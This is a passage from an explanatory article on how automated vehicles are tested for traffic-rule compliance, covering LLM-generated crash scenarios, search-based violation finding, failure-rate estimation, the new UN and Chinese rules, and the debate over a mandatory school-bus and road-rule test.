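GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the written summary, the sketch of the crash and the relevant California rules, and fills in a form much like TARGET's. A template turns the form into a program for the CARLA simulator. The program draws speeds and starting positions from ranges, and the researchers generated 2,000 variants of each scenario.

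The model's forms for 50 cases were compared with forms written by people. The model got all of the weather and road details right, 97% of the details about road users, and 98% of those about the traffic rules involved. This is good evidence that it can extract these details from crash reports.

Reports often omit details that a simulator needs, so the program fills them in. If the speed is missing, it uses 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The summary of the Volkswagen crash gives no speeds. If both cars travel at the default 36 km/h and the drift begins when they are 60 metres apart, the oncoming car has 3 seconds to react. If both travel at 90 km/h, it has 1.2 seconds. Varying the speed between 8 and 12 metres per second, as in the template's example, would never produce the harder 90 km/h version.

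Safa and colleagues ran the scenarios with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and report that the runs consistently reproduced the violations in the original crashes. This is an odd measure of success, because a good driving system should avoid some of those violations. One T-intersection scenario included the brake failure that had forced a vehicle into the junction, so it can't show whether the software would have stopped with working brakes. A fairer test puts the automated system in the place of a driver who still had a choice, as Waymo's researchers did with the fatal crashes in Chandler.

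Crash databases also have gaps. They record human drivers' mistakes, such as falling asleep, and leave out violations that hurt nobody, such as Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin. The form has only two vehicle types, car and truck, so it can't distinguish a school bus or an ambulance from other vehicles. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, found that studies based on existing crash data do not explicitly discuss how much their scenarios cover.

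### Searching a simulator for violations

A third method, used in *LawBreaker*, starts from real traffic laws and searches for scenarios in which the car breaks them. According to Deng and colleagues, users first translate each law by hand into temporal logic, the notation used earlier for the school-bus rule, and a search program then varies the scenario.

A search for unlisted scenarios works best with a number that measures how close the car came to a violation. In a school bus scenario, this could be the distance between the car and the bus when the car stops. Suppose the car stops 8 metres short. The program moves a parked van, delays a pedestrian or changes the car's starting speed, and keeps the changes that shorten the distance. After many rounds the gap might be 3 metres, and after more rounds the car might fail to stop in time.

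A search like this can find the same violation again and again. *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (2023) therefore aims to find many different violations. It counts 81 distinct ways to violate 13 testable articles of Chinese traffic law, and 43 ways to violate 16 articles of Singapore's. With these counts, a tester can see how many ways the search has not yet found.

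However many violations a search finds, their number is not a failure rate, because the program deliberately picked difficult conditions. Importance sampling can correct for this. Suppose a car fails whenever a truck hides a police officer for more than five seconds, which happens in one encounter out of 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary runs, a tester would expect to see this 0.1 times. If the tester makes it happen in one run out of ten, it occurs about 100 times, and each failure then counts as only 1/1,000 of a failure:

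estimated failure rate = 100 × (1/1,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000

Adaptive versions use the early runs to choose which conditions to favour in later ones. They need far fewer runs when failures are rare, but they can concentrate on the first kind of failure they find and miss another. The estimate also depends on the assumed exposure. If long blockages are ten times as common as assumed, the true failure rate is ten times as high as the estimate.

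Cai and colleagues compare the size of DriveReg with TARGET, LawBreaker and VioHawk, another set based on traffic rules.

| Suite | Rules | Scenarios | Scenarios per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioHawk | 27 | 42 | 1.6 |
| TARGET | 54 | 284 | 5.3 |
| LawBreaker | 24 | 173 | 7.2 |
| DriveReg | 562 | 500 | 0.9 |

TARGET and LawBreaker test few rules but test each one several times, which gives them a better chance of reaching the exceptions. A search that tried the waiting car in different positions around the bus could plausibly have found Waymo's school-bus fault, but only if it ran Waymo's own software.

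### Official catalogues

Regulators and standards bodies draw up lists too. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, concentrates on a few conflicts in which another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. Suryana and colleagues describe the UN's reference models of a "competent and careful" driver for these situations. The tester simulates this driver at many combinations of speed and distance, and the automated system should avoid every crash that the driver would avoid.

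ISO 34502, another standard from 2022, uses a grid instead. It combines road layouts with the movements of the car and the vehicles around it, and adds disturbances to the car's sensors and handling. A grid makes it hard to overlook a combination, but it contains only the rows and columns that somebody chose. A newer international standard sets out how to evaluate the scenarios themselves, according to Xinhua's *China-led intl standard for autonomous driving test scenarios released* (2025).

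The EU's 2022 rules cover the approval of fully automated vehicles for four kinds of use. National authorities or their technical services assess each system against a list of technical requirements. An amendment (European Union, 2026) revised the assessment procedure and added requirements for automated valet parking.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, but the rules set no single pass mark. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, explains that the rules rely on a safety case,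 in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

The forum adopted two texts under separate treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the texts as Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. UN News expected the new framework to enter into force within about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on July 28, and it counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the notice. That period was still running in early December 2026 and can't end before late January 2027, which fits the January date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). At least two rounds of amendments are already planned.

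China has gone further towards an official test of compliance with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) summarises a method with 12 driving tasks and 398 criteria that the authorities were using in a pilot of Level 3 cars. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports that China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on July 30, 2026, and that it is due to take effect on July 1, 2027. The standard includes standardised test scenarios, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026).

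### Unrealistic tests, rehearsed answers and wrong labels

A fair objection to generated scenarios is that many would never happen. A search program that controls a pedestrian may learn to send the pedestrian straight into the car's path, because that always produces a collision. If the reference driver, which represents a competent driver, would also have crashed, the tester can discard the run. This check doesn't remove absurd scenarios in which the crash was avoidable, so a person still has to review those or the tester has to compare them with recorded traffic.

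Developers can also train a system on a published catalogue until it passes. Keeping some scenarios hidden works for a written suite, but in a track test the car's own cameras record the scenario, so the company knows it afterwards. A regulator running track tests would need a steady supply of new scenarios.

Another reply is to publish the situation and vary the details on the day of the test. With five speeds, five distances, four positions for the bus and three lengths of stop, one school-bus item becomes 300 tests. A company that trains its cars to pass all 300 has largely taught them to stop for school buses, which is what the regulator wants. But varying the details doesn't add new kinds of situation. The 2,000 variants of the Volkswagen crash all involve a vehicle that drifts across the centre line.

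Larger suites have the same labelling problems as small ones. In TARGET, the language model writes the expected behaviour as well as the scene, so if it misreads a rule, the test marks the wrong behaviour as correct. People don't always agree on the right answer either. Safa and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.68 for the human reference in the TARGET study, which is substantial agreement but leaves many disputes. Automatic variation also copies mistakes. When one crash scenario is varied into 2,000 tests, a wrong label on it makes all of them wrong.

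### A mandatory road-rule test

Koopman wants American regulators to consider adding tests of whether vehicles obey high-risk road rules to the federal vehicle safety standards. The tests would cover school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crosswalks and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a vehicle safe. But a test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road, and it would give regulators a firmer basis for a recall if a vehicle that passed later broke the same rules in traffic.

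Even a short test can realistically provide the first benefit, because it can stop cars that fail often while passing most cars that rarely fail. Suppose a car must complete 30 varied runs without a failure. A car that fails one time in five has about a 0.1% chance of passing, while a car that fails one time in 1,000 has a 97% chance.

A test required only before launch would have missed Waymo's school-bus fault, because a later update introduced it. Koopman's second benefit looks stronger in this case. In November 2025, NHTSA was still asking Waymo whether it would file a recall. If the federal standards had included a school-bus requirement, the agency could have cited it.

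A reader who commented on Koopman's article argued against this emphasis on road rules. The reader asked whether self-driving cars would be worth accepting if they were much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations, and added that human drivers also break traffic rules every day.

Waymo's record partly supports this objection. Its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. If a failed school-bus test grounded the whole fleet for a month and people drove those 16 million miles instead, about 50 more vehicles would be in injury crashes at these rates, which could easily be more harm than the fault itself would cause.

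This is a good argument against grounding a fleet over one failure, but a weaker one against testing. A regulator could restrict the cars only around school buses. Koopman himself suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations lead to either a suspension or a ban on driving in the situation the cars mishandle.

A mandatory test is compatible with the UN's approach, which relies on a safety case. A safety case depends heavily on what the company knows about its own cars, and a test would let a regulator check a few of the company's claims for itself. The argument for relying on the safety case alone is that it can address hazards specific to one company's software, whereas a fixed test covers the hazards that regulators knew about when they wrote it. A test written into law may also be slower to change than the UN rules, which *First UN Global Regulations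 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the beginning of an evolving framework.
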